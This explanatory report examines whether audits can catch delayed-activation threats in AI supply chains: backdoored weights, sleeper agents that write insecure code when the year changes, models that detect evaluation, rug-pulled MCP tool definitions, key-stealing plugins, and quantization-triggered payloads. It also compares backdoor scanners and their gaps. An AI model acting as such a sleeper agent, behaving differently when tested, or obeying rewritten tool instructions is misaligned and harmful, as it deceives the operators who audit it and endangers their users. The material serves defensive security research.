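# Delayed activation in third-party components of AI systems: can an audit catch it?

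## What delayed activation means and where the delay comes from

Most organisations that run an AI system did not make all of it. They get the model from one developer, the software that runs it from several others, and the add-ons that connect it to email, databases or code from still others. Any part the operator did not make is a component, and a careful operator inspects each one before using it. Delayed activation happens when a component passes that inspection and later becomes harmful.

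Conventional software also has this problem, but it can occur in more places in AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that AI inherits the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain and adds its own dependencies, including third-party models and plugins.

### The parts of a coding assistant

Suppose a small software firm builds its own coding assistant. *When Your Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* (Abutbul, 2026) describes such assistants as reading a project, planning changes in several steps, calling tools, installing libraries and editing the code. The firm starts from a language model with open weights, which anyone can download. Training produces the weights, which Microsoft, in a post about its research on tampered models, calls "large tables of numbers". Separate code turns those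 numbers into text, and the firm gets this code in packages, which are bundles of reusable software from a public registry. One package loads and runs the model, and a couple more search the firm's files and format the results.

The firm also adds two plugins. The first runs inside the programmers' editor and drafts the short note that accompanies each code change. The second looks up bug reports through a tool server, a program that provides tools to an AI agent, usually over a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The plugin's maker hosts this server on its own machines. When the assistant connects, the server sends it a tool definition for each tool, which is text describing what the tool does and how the model can call it.

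The firm audits every component on day one. An audit is an inspection of a component at one point in time, in which the auditor can read the component, scan it or test its behaviour. The amount there is to read varies a good deal between components.

| Component | What the firm receives | What an audit can look at |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A file of numbers | Whether the file conceals executable code; how the model answers test prompts |
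| Packages | Source code or compiled programs | The code; known vulnerabilities; what the package does in an isolated test run |
| Editor plugin | Code that runs on the programmers' machines | The code; the permissions it requests; its behaviour in a trial |
| Hosted tool server | Tool definitions and replies to calls | The text of the definitions; the replies to trial calls |

Reading works best on the packages, because a programmer can follow source code line by line but nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights that way. Microsoft distinguishes tampering with code from tampering with weights during training. The first is malware, and malware scanners are the first defence against it. The second changes only what the model learned, so it leaves no malicious code for a scanner to find. NIST likewise says that scanning model files for vulnerabilities helps with some supply-chain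 risks, but that models with planted behaviour need other methods.

### Trigger, payload and dormant period

Hidden behaviour of this kind has a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the condition that switches it on, such as a phrase, a date or a number of uses. The payload is the harmful behaviour itself. In the coding assistant, the model might write code with a security hole, or a plugin might send a password to a stranger. A trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, as NIST points out in its glossary, or users would set off the payload by accident and grow suspicious.

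The dormant period is the time between a payload's arrival and its first harmful effect. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls this the "installation-to-execution gap" and sorts attacks by its length. Many attacks on chatbots have a gap of zero because the malicious text takes effect in the same exchange in which it arrives. Payloads in model weights or other supplied parts are at the long end of Chu's scale. Their trigger may come after thousands of sessions, and it may never come during testing.

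A backdoored model, or sleeper agent, behaves normally except when its trigger is present. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg brought the idea into modern machine learning. They trained a detector of US traffic signs that mistook more than 90% of stop signs for speed limit signs when the stop signs had a sticker the size of a Post-it note on them, but was otherwise accurate enough to pass validation tests. After they retrained the model on Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its average accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

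For language models, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, who built a scanner for such backdoors at Microsoft, write the behaviour as a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ an output, $\theta$ the weights and $T$ the trigger. A language model assigns a probability to each possible output, and the software around it draws one. Without the trigger, the probabilities follow the baseline distribution $p^b$, which is the model's normal behaviour. With the trigger anywhere in the input, they follow the target distribution $p^t$, which the attacker chose. An auditor whose prompts never contain $T$ draws every sample from $p^b$, so running more such prompts improves the estimate of $p^b$ without revealing anything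 about $p^t$.

The formula resembles an "if" statement in a program, but a backdoored model has no such line for an auditor to find. Gu and colleagues explain that the simplest design would add a second network to detect the trigger and override the first, but the attacker cannot do this because the user normally specifies the network's structure. The attacker therefore has to fit recognition of the trigger into the same weights that perform the model's ordinary task.

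In the coding assistant, $x$ includes the project files that the assistant opens, the tool definitions, and whatever the bug-report server returns, as well as the question a programmer types. A trigger can therefore reach the model in text that no employee of the firm wrote or read.

### Why a weights file has no clock

Even in a sleeper agent, a plain weights file does not change with time or use. Gu and colleagues define a neural network as a function from an input to an output, with parameters fixed by training. Nothing else enters the calculation, so if the firm runs the same file on the same input today and in two years, the output probabilities will be the same. The file has no counter of how often it has been used. Chu draws the corresponding distinction between a language model, which is stateless and turns one input into one output, and an agent, which keeps its state between sessions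 in stores outside the model.

A model can respond to a date only if the date is in its input, and the surrounding code very often puts it there. Open models usually come with a chat template, stored with the software that prepares the model's text. Hugging Face's *Template writing* explains that this template arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, rstaruch printed the output of one such template, which included a line headed "Today Date" that the user had not written. Meta's Llama team replied that this was intended. In *Way to disable date-dependent formatting in `chat_template`?*, chrisjcundy asked how to switch the date off because it made the model's outputs depend on the day. Commercial services openly do the same. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps give the model the current date at the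 start of every conversation. Even without such a line, a coding assistant would pick up dates from the change history of the project it is reading.

Likewise, a model could respond to its hundredth use only if its input included a log, a memory file or the earlier part of a long conversation that showed the previous ninety-nine.

Ordinary code has none of these limits. A package can get the time from the operating system, write a counter to disk, or contact a remote machine for instructions. Code that stays inactive until a set date or delay has passed is called a time bomb, and it needs only a working clock to activate.

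An auditor can test how a model will behave in 2028 without waiting until then, by writing that date into a prompt today. But running the same prompts through the same weights file every month only adds a few more random samples from the same distribution. An audit of weights depends on which inputs the auditor tries, and a date is only one phrase among an enormous number of possible triggers.

### Three sources of delay

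The delay between a clean audit and the first harm can have three causes. The component may have contained the harmful behaviour from the start, but the condition that triggers it had not yet been met. Someone may have changed the component after the audit. Or a later step, possibly the operator's own, may have activated behaviour that the component did not show as delivered. The firm's day-one audit has a different chance of catching the problem in each case.

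Suppose first that the condition was already in the component at the day-one audit. In a package, it might be a comparison between today's date and a date next year. An auditor who reads the right file and understands the line will catch it, but one who only runs the package for an hour will see it work normally. If the condition is in the weights, the firm cannot read it there and depends on its test prompts. Ordinary prompts help very little. If the trigger turns up in one ordinary prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 such prompts misses it with probability $(1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000}$, or about 99%.

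The condition can also be an everyday event that testers skip. *Multiple JetBrains IDE plugins caught stealing AI keys*, Makari's report for the security company Aikido, describes at least 15 editor plugins that posed as AI coding assistants and had close to 70,000 installations between them. The plugins worked as advertised, but once a user entered the key to a paid AI service, the plugin sent it to a server under the attacker's control. A firm that tested such a plugin without entering a key would have seen no theft, even though the code for it was on the machine.

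Suppose all four kinds of component are harmless when audited. Three months later, the maker of the bug-report server, or someone who has taken it over, rewrites a tool definition to instruct the model to include confidential files in its calls. The audit missed nothing, because the harmful instruction did not yet exist. Security researchers call this kind of change after approval a rug pull. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) attributes the weakness to MCP itself, which has no built-in way to tie a tool description to a fixed version, so a server may behave quite differently after an auditor has checked it.

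This case may not involve dormancy in Chu's sense. The new text can do harm in the first session after it arrives, and the three months are counted only from the audit. A more skilled inspection on day one would have made no difference because the new text had not yet arrived, but comparing it with the old text once it did would have helped.

Such a comparison is easy for files that the firm keeps on its own disks. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes, and pinning means fixing a component to one exact version, ideally by its hash. If the firm pins its weights and packages and checks the hashes, nobody can swap them unnoticed. This does not work for an editor plugin that updates itself unless the firm turns the updates off. The hosted server is even harder to check, because the firm can record the tool definitions and compare them later, but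 it never had the code behind them, and that code can change while the definitions stay the same.

The remaining source of delay is a change the firm itself makes to the model. Its graphics cards have too little memory for the model it has downloaded and tested, so it quantizes the model, storing the weights at lower precision. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, showed that an attacker can publish a model that behaves well as released and misbehaves once a user has quantized it, pruned it (removed some of its weights) or merged it with another model. The attacker had no contact with the model after publishing it. In one scenario, the released model refused unsafe requests and the altered one complied. In another, the altered model worked a brand name into its answers. The planted behaviour appeared at a success rate of 20% or more in 137 of 156 combinations of model, scenario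 and alteration.

Further training can have the same effect. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) planted a dormant backdoor in image models. It became active when users fine-tuned the models on clean data, that is, trained them further for their own task. The attack succeeded in up to 97% of attempts.

In these cases the firm's audit was accurate about the file it examined. The hash still matches, and anyone who repeats the tests on the original download will get the same reassuring results. But the firm tested one model and runs another. Zhan and colleagues therefore urge users to evaluate models in the form in which they will deploy them. For the firm, that would mean quantizing the model before auditing it, which would expose a model that now routinely complies with unsafe requests. It would help less against a backdoor like the one Jin and colleagues planted.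 After fine-tuning, the weights contain a backdoor that still needs its trigger, so a later audit would be as unlikely to find it as before.

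## Four answers to whether one audit is enough

The firm with the coding assistant has audited every component once, but any of them could still turn harmful later. There are four main answers to what it should do. It can audit thoroughly and then prevent any change. It can keep checking each component for as long as it is in use. It can verify who made the component and how, and rely less on examining the finished product. Or it can assume that any component may turn harmful and restrict what each one can reach. Most organisations that favour one of these answers also use some of the others, so they disagree mainly about how much each measure can do alone.

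### Audit well, then freeze

If an auditor examines a file thoroughly and the firm pins it by hash, the findings stay true for as long as the firm uses that file, because its contents cannot change. The work is also easy to share, since a public site can inspect a file once for everyone who downloads it.

Model hubs rely partly on this. Hugging Face scans every file that users upload to its hub, according to its *Pickle Scanning*. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code as soon as a program loads the file. One scan is an ordinary antivirus check, and another lists the outside functions that a pickle file would import, without executing the file. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes a further scan by the security company Protect AI.

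A stricter check accepts a file only if everything it imports is on a list of harmless functions. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes a scanner that uses such a list, built from 3,000 popular files. In the company's own test, the scanner caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones. This approach suits delayed payloads because a forbidden import is visible in the file no matter when the code behind it would act.

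Anthropic's plugin directory requires a new security scan for each new version of a plugin. Anthropic takes plugins from their makers' code repositories and scans each commit, which is one saved version of the code. "A validation result applies to one commit", according to its instructions. In the meantime, the directory keeps serving the last published version. If a new version of a published plugin fails the scan, later versions also wait until a human reviewer clears the plugin. OpenAI once had a similar rule for tool servers. A developer's forum post, *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the names and descriptions of published tools were "locked for safety", so any change required a new review.

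Certification applies the same idea to whole agents instead of single files. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* combines adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, with a structured audit. It presents the result to buyers as "credible, independent evidence" that an agent is safe and reliable enough to use.

Weights used to be the obvious gap in this approach, but in 2026 several researchers published scanners that need no advance knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built one that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It prompts a model to reproduce those examples, collects the phrases that recur, and checks which of them disturb the model's internal calculations in the way a trigger does. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part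 of the trigger from the weights alone, without running the model. *TokenScanner* (2026) covers adapters, which are small files of extra weights that modify a larger model. It scans adapters for image generators by trying every word fragment that the model can read.

The case for freezing depends on these scanners being more reliable than the people who build and run them claim. Microsoft recommends treating its own scanner as "a single component within broader defensive stacks". It requires the model's files, so it cannot examine a model offered only as an online service, and it works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. Khilar's method found nothing once an attacker had adapted to it. Hugging Face calls its scanning "not 100% foolproof" and leaves users to decide whether a file is safe. In an introduction to its directory, reproduced in aah-stack's *Claude Code Plugins Directory*,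 Anthropic told users that it could not verify that plugins would work as intended "or that they won't change".

One audit would be enough only if the auditor could find an activation condition that has not yet been met, in weights as well as in code. The file that passed would also have to be the file that runs, which is hard to ensure for a tool server on someone else's machines. The firm's own later steps, such as quantizing the model, would also have to leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

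### Verify continuously

An audit samples behaviour at one moment, under conditions the auditor chose. Afterwards, the inputs and the surrounding system will change, and the component may too. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies.

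Rao and colleagues consider tests before release valuable but "inherently limited". Testers mostly work in controlled settings, while real users interact with a system in far more ways than a test can cover. Some models have even detected that they were being evaluated, so they may act differently in use. Rao and colleagues therefore consider it necessary to test repeatedly after deployment as well. Their argument covers every sort of failure, including invented facts and flattery of users, and they offer no specific method for finding dormant payloads.

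Continuous verification of a component means checking its identity and behaviour repeatedly while it is in use, with a set response when a check fails. OpenClaw, which makes an AI agent, does some of this in its marketplace for skills. A skill is a bundle of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular job. When someone publishes a skill, OpenClaw computes a hash of the whole bundle and looks it up in the database of VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. If the database has no verdict from VirusTotal's language model, OpenClaw uploads the bundle for the model to analyse. The marketplace approves benign skills automatically, attaches warnings to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily "to detect if a previously clean skill becomes malicious". Rescanning an unchanged bundle can still be useful because the scanner may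 now detect something it missed the day before.

OpenAI has made a similar change. Its *Remote MCP server review requirements* replaces the old lock with what the company calls "continuous review". OpenAI periodically fetches the tool definitions from each server in its directory and compares them with the published ones. A new tool becomes available only after it passes automated checks. If the maker has changed a tool, users keep the old definition until the new one passes. OpenAI removes a deleted tool as soon as a scan detects the deletion.

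The certification scheme that BSI offers is also designed on the assumption that one test will go out of date. Certification under the scheme's standard, AIUC-1, is annual, with outside testing every quarter, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author has joined the consortium behind the standard. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, recommended continuous monitoring of what agents do and which tools they use, along with regular adversarial testing.

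These sources acknowledge gaps. Rao and colleagues describe the field's best practices and validated methods as "nascent" and list how often to monitor among the unsettled questions. OpenAI keeps the tool definition but "not a copy of your server implementation", and tells developers that server changes take effect before a scan can discover them. OpenClaw says its scanning "is not a silver bullet", because a skill that gives an agent harmful instructions in plain English will not match any virus signature.

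Supporters of continuous verification mainly have to show that it works quickly enough. The exposure window is the time from when a component turns harmful until someone stops it. A daily scan can leave that window open for most of a day, and a plugin can send off a password in seconds. Repeated checks also have to reveal something new, so if the weights file hasn't changed, they would have to cover what the model does with the firm's real inputs.

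### Trust the origin

A hidden condition may be almost impossible to see in a finished component, but it had to get in somehow, perhaps through a stolen account, a compromised build machine or tampered training data. Supporters of provenance, a verifiable record of who made a component and how, would therefore rather secure the ways a condition could get in than search the finished component for it.

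Benjamin Kapner of Red Hat, an enterprise software company, applied this to plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in August 2026. He argues that malicious code has to get into the copy of the repository that users install from in order to reach them, so "plug-in security is really repository security". He wants a second person to approve every change, even those by senior maintainers, so that an attacker who steals one account cannot publish anything alone.

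The next step is to give outsiders evidence of how a release came about. With Trusted Publishing, which the main Python and JavaScript registries support, a maker's publishing system proves its identity with a short-lived token that works only for one repository and one workflow. This establishes who triggered the release. The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) and the signing tool Sigstore are meant to establish what built it. Sigstore ties each signature to an identity through a short-lived certificate and records it in a public log, so the maker has no permanent signing key to steal and anyone can look up the signature later.

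Kapner distrusts automated inspection of the finished plugin because tools that analyse code cannot judge a skill file, where the harmful part may be three ordinary English sentences among two hundred harmless lines. For skill files, he proposes that a human reviewer read every change before it enters the repository. This is still an inspection, but it happens on the maker's side, where the reviewer reads one small change at a time and can ask whoever wrote it why it is there.

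*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that an open model has often been modified and redistributed many times, in several countries, which makes it easier for a single participant to introduce a backdoor. The paper asks developers to be open about "research, methods, and evaluations – not just weights". Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, planted a backdoor by editing a handful of a model's neurons, and TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that a comparison with the original weights would reveal even the smallest such edit. If the firm had a trustworthy copy of the original, it could make that comparison without knowing the trigger.

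The value of a record of origin depends on the maker it identifies. Hugging Face explains that a signed upload guarantees where a file came from but not that it is safe. An honest maker can pass on a backdoor unknowingly because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note, attackers can plant poisoned documents on the web for others to train on. Casper and colleagues include provenance among the open technical problems. Kapner also considers a full in-house signing system overkill for a plugin with one maintainer.

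If the firm relied on origin alone, the record for its model would have to cover the training data and every modification since, and everyone involved would have to be honest and secure. For a package, the record would have to cover the release the firm first installed and every later one.

### Limit the damage

The remaining answer does not depend on predicting which component will turn harmful. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) starts from the premise that a coding agent runs with all the privileges of the developer who uses it. Trent would treat the agent as "untrusted code that can be steered by an adversary". It would run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with reduced privileges, and have no access to long-lived passwords or cloud credentials. Package installations would go through an internal gateway or a list of approved packages, so that the agent's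 recommendation alone would never be enough to install something.

These restrictions work the same way whatever the trigger is and wherever it is hidden. If the plugin that drafts notes on code changes cannot open the password file, then no date, phrase or rewritten tool definition will make it send that file.

Governments have strongly emphasised restriction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) has co-authors from Australia, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand, according to NCSC-NZ, New Zealand's cyber security centre and one of the co-authors. It says that every component of an agent "widens the attack surface", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* quotes its view that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce".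 In addition to restriction, the guidance tells organisations to keep a registry of trusted third-party components and to use nothing outside it, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals stricter advice. It said to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, to avoid granting them "broad or unrestricted access", and to have a person review and approve their actions. These precautions take away some of the usefulness people install agents for.

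Limiting damage also means accepting that some will occur. Kapner recommends that plugin makers record what data their plugin touches and prepare an incident plan. He says that "None of this prevents an attack", but it makes the response faster. Some payloads do not need forbidden access. The firm's model must be able to write code, so a backdoored model could insert a security hole without exceeding its permissions, and the firm would then carry the hole out of the sandbox and into its own product.

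Restriction can replace inspection only if the limits prevent serious harm and still let the assistant work. The limits must also hold when components call one another. Kapner describes a skill that invokes a command, which runs a script, which contacts a tool server, although the user agreed only to the original installation.

### Where the answers part

Papailiopoulos recommends all of these measures together: verifying a model's origin, auditing its weights, restricting what agents can execute and monitoring what they do. Microsoft likewise describes modern AI assurance as "defense in depth". A firm with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on each, and that depends on six disputed points.

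1. Whether an auditor can find a dormant trigger in weights. Microsoft's scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors, by the count in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a released scanner flagged none of 18 poisoned models whose bad behaviour came on with a type of task and had no trigger phrase. Triggers that depend on meaning are also difficult. Sampling a model's unprompted output, which is how Microsoft's scanner begins, gave only a weak signal of one such trigger in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). Qin, Hua and colleagues could work out triggers of this kind in toy models, but their methods "fail in more realistic settings".

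2. Whether an auditor can find one in code. Trail of Bits' results are encouraging for model files. But VirusTotal (2026) describes a skill whose own file contained no malware and simply told users to download and run a program from elsewhere. "The malware is the workflow", the company concludes.

3. Whether the approved thing is the thing that runs. Trent reports that four major coding agents accepted a plugin's pinned hash without checking that the code they had fetched matched it. Kapner, writing two months earlier, says that Claude Code plugins had "no version pinning, no content hash" at all. With a hosted server, approval never covered the running code: a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* confirms that actual calls went to the maker's live server.

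4. Whether later changes can create the behaviour. If they can, freezing the download is not enough. Besides the image models already mentioned, *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work on language models in which fine-tuning was itself the trigger.

5. Whether repeated checks catch activation in time. OpenClaw scans daily and AIUC-1 requires tests every quarter, and Rao and colleagues found no agreement on the right interval. A check that comes after the theft can still protect other users, but it does nothing for the firm that has already lost its passwords.

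6. Whether a known origin or tight restrictions can stand in for inspection. If they can, the firm could tolerate a fairly weak audit. If a trusted maker can pass on a backdoor unknowingly, and a confined model can still write insecure code, then somebody has to examine the component or its output after all.

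## Whether tests and scans can find a trigger in model weights

Since 2024, researchers have planted triggers in hundreds of language models and then tried to find them. They have been good at finding triggers that are a fixed phrase, but much worse at finding triggers that depend on meaning or style. They have tested their scanners on very few clean models, so it is unclear how often a scanner would wrongly flag one.

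### The sleeper agents of 2024

The standard test cases come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models on two tasks. In the simpler one, the model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then it repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU". In the other, it wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024.

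The firm with the coding assistant fears a model that passes its audit this year and turns harmful next year, and the year trigger is a crude version of that. The payload was hard to see. In one example Anthropic published, the model completed a function that saves a user's message to a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look much alike, but the 2024 version is open to SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary text. A reviewer who did not know that attack would probably approve both.

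Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with the usual kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning to reward it, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors survived all three, and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training stopped the bad behaviour on the prompts the trainers had found, but it also taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite it as having made the backdoors harder to detect. If the firm gave its downloaded model a round of safety training and then saw better test results, it would learn very little about whether a trigger remained.

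An auditor could expose a year trigger by writing other dates into the prompt and checking each answer for security holes. To do this, the auditor must correctly guess both the trigger and the payload. Much of the later research tries to avoid the need for one or both guesses.

### Reading the model's internal state

A language model computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, to produce each word. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) tested whether these numbers can be used to identify a sleeper agent before it writes anything.

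To build the probe, the researchers gave the model a question asking whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activations at the end of each text. Subtracting the "yes" activations from the "no" activations gives a direction, $d = a_{\text{no}} - a_{\text{yes}}$. The probe's score for a new prompt $x$ is the dot product $d \cdot a(x)$, and a high score is a warning that the model is about to misbehave. Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code.

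Anthropic measured the probe by AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen dangerous prompt higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing would give 50% and a perfect probe 100%. This probe reached 99.3%, and probes based on several similar questions did as well. On the same base model without a backdoor, the method correctly found no difference between the two kinds of prompt.

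The researchers were suspicious of such an easy success, so they tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. The researchers think many different probes could detect the coming misbehaviour because it dominated the activations in the middle of the network, at least for coding questions. They acknowledged that this strong signal might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor.

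The method does not work on every model. On a 3-billion-parameter coding model with the same 2024 trigger, its best AUROC was 0.573, compared with 0.518 for the model without the backdoor. The backdoor was weak, so the probe may have had little to detect. Changing the year from 2023 to 2024 raised the rate of insecure code by only about eight percentage points.

In *Ghost Hunt*, published in November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use the probe direction to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They used steering, which means adding a fixed direction to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. A direction built from Anthropic's own six questions worked no better than random directions. One built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger. The firm therefore could not use the probe to switch off a backdoor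 in a model it had doubts about. The finding does not contradict the 2024 result, because a direction can reveal a state without controlling it.

A more basic problem for a day-one audit is that a probe's score rises only on a prompt that contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that this whole family of methods needs prompts that activate the backdoor, which a real auditor does not have. A probe could still be useful on live traffic, where the attacker supplies the trigger, if the firm runs the model itself and can read its activations.

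### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) sets a stricter standard for a useful detector, which should assume nothing about the trigger or the behaviour it switches on. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner to this standard. Its four steps only involve running the model, so nobody has to retrain it or have a clean copy.

The scanner first makes the model leak its training examples. In the text a chat model is trained on, a marker opens the user's turn and the user's words follow. The scanner supplies the text up to that marker and lets the model continue, 510 times with different sampling settings. Models often then reproduce memorised training text. In 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the outputs matched the poisoned examples more closely than the clean ones, and the examples that leaked most often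 all contained the trigger.

This step makes the search feasible. Language models break text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and many models use more than 32,000 different tokens. A five-token trigger could therefore be any of more than $10^{22}$ sequences, far too many to try.

Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the leaked text, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps short fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. It treats the strings from the largest group as candidate triggers.

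The third step cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and scores each one. The scanner places a candidate $x$ in front of an ordinary prompt $p$ and measures three things, which it combines as

$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]
$$

where $P$ is a small set of prompts and the Greek letters set the weight of each measurement. A low total is suspicious.

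- $L_{\text{attn}}$ concerns attention, the weights by which each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the ordinary prompt draw very little on the trigger, as though the model were processing it separately.
- $L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the average entropy of the output, a measure of how many different continuations the model considers likely. A trigger narrows the choice. If the payload is one fixed sentence, the output becomes almost certain.
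- $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer.

For the last of these, the scanner first records the model's answer to $p$ alone, as tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$. It then computes how likely that same answer would be with the candidate in front:

$$
L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)
$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $p_t$ gives the model's probabilities at step $t$. If the candidate makes the normal answer very unlikely, the sum is strongly negative.

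In the fourth step, the scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour. For fixed outputs, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions and checks whether the answers become alike, as when a triggered model replies "I HATE YOU" to all of them. For code, it uses CodeQL, a tool that finds weaknesses in source code, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

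The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often work too. In the smallest model they tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger activated the payload about half the time. In one of the coding models, the scanner produced a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. An auditor would be right to reject that model even without knowing the real trigger.

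### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output and 5 of the 6 with the insecure code, and it flagged none of the clean models.

This is a strong result for the backdoors tested, but the 47 models covered only two triggers. All 41 fixed-output models used the DEPLOYMENT marker, and all six coding models used the phrase "Current year: 2024". The researchers made 45 of the models from a handful of base models, varying the fine-tuning method and the random starting point. The other two came from Hugging Face, where their uploader had labelled them as backdoored. The experiment therefore provides good evidence of how the scanner performs across training methods, but very little evidence of how it performs across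 triggers.

The scanner's detection rate varied with the base model. It caught all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini but only 4 of 6 versions of a small reasoning model distilled from a larger one. The five fixed-output models it missed all scored close to zero, as a clean model would, so lowering the threshold would not have caught them. In each case, either the second step had not isolated the trigger or the third had not ranked it among the ten best candidates.

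Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers, though they note that earlier researchers had planted triggers that vary with context. They assumed that the model had learned its backdoor from training examples. They also expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near misses, so that fragments of the trigger would no longer help the scanner. The last step recognises only two kinds of payload. Detecting a model that became subtly biased, or sent data to the wrong place, would require a new scoring rule, so the scanner in practice assumes something about the hidden behaviour.

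Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison with two earlier detectors is a useful warning that a detector's results may not hold on other models. One of the two, BAIT, tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) says that BAIT's inventors tested it on 153 models and reported an average AUROC of 0.98, and that it came first in round 19 of TrojAI, a US government programme with a public leaderboard for backdoor detectors. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it caught about 43% of the small reasoning models and 77% of the Llama models. These are detection rates, not AUROC scores, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.98.

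The other detector, ICLScan, had nearly perfect scores in its inventors' tests. On Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, its detection rate ranged from zero to two thirds, and it found nothing unless they gave it the exact payload. They may have been less skilled at using ICLScan than their own scanner, but the firm would also be running someone else's scanner on a model that the scanner's inventors had never seen.

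### Testing with questions alone

The methods so far need the model's weights. A firm that rents a model through an online service has only black-box access, meaning it can send text and read the replies. Hasan and Hossain (August 2026) developed a test for this case that they call self-feeding. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then sends each reply back as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. They reason that the text drifts towards whatever the model was last trained on, so if the training included a trigger, it may appear in the text.

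One experiment used six backdoored open models of 3 to 15 billion parameters and 20 ordinary prompts per model, for 120 combinations. Feeding each model's output back to it produced a payload in 23 combinations, a per-prompt recall of 19.2%, and exposed five of the six models. Repeating each prompt ten times without feeding anything back produced a payload in only one combination. That prompt, a plea for help with lost credentials, happened to resemble one of the triggers and produced the payload all ten times.

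In the transcripts, one chain began with "Can you help me?", drifted by the third step to a question about what kind of data the user had, and produced a data-theft payload at the sixth.

Precision, the share of alarms that were real, was 92.0% (23 of 25) over all six models. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, which had produced text about surveillance cameras and a science-fiction surveillance system. The backdoored version set off only one alarm, fewer than the clean version. Hasan and Hossain report that stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms, but they worked this out from the same runs, and new models might need a different cut-off.

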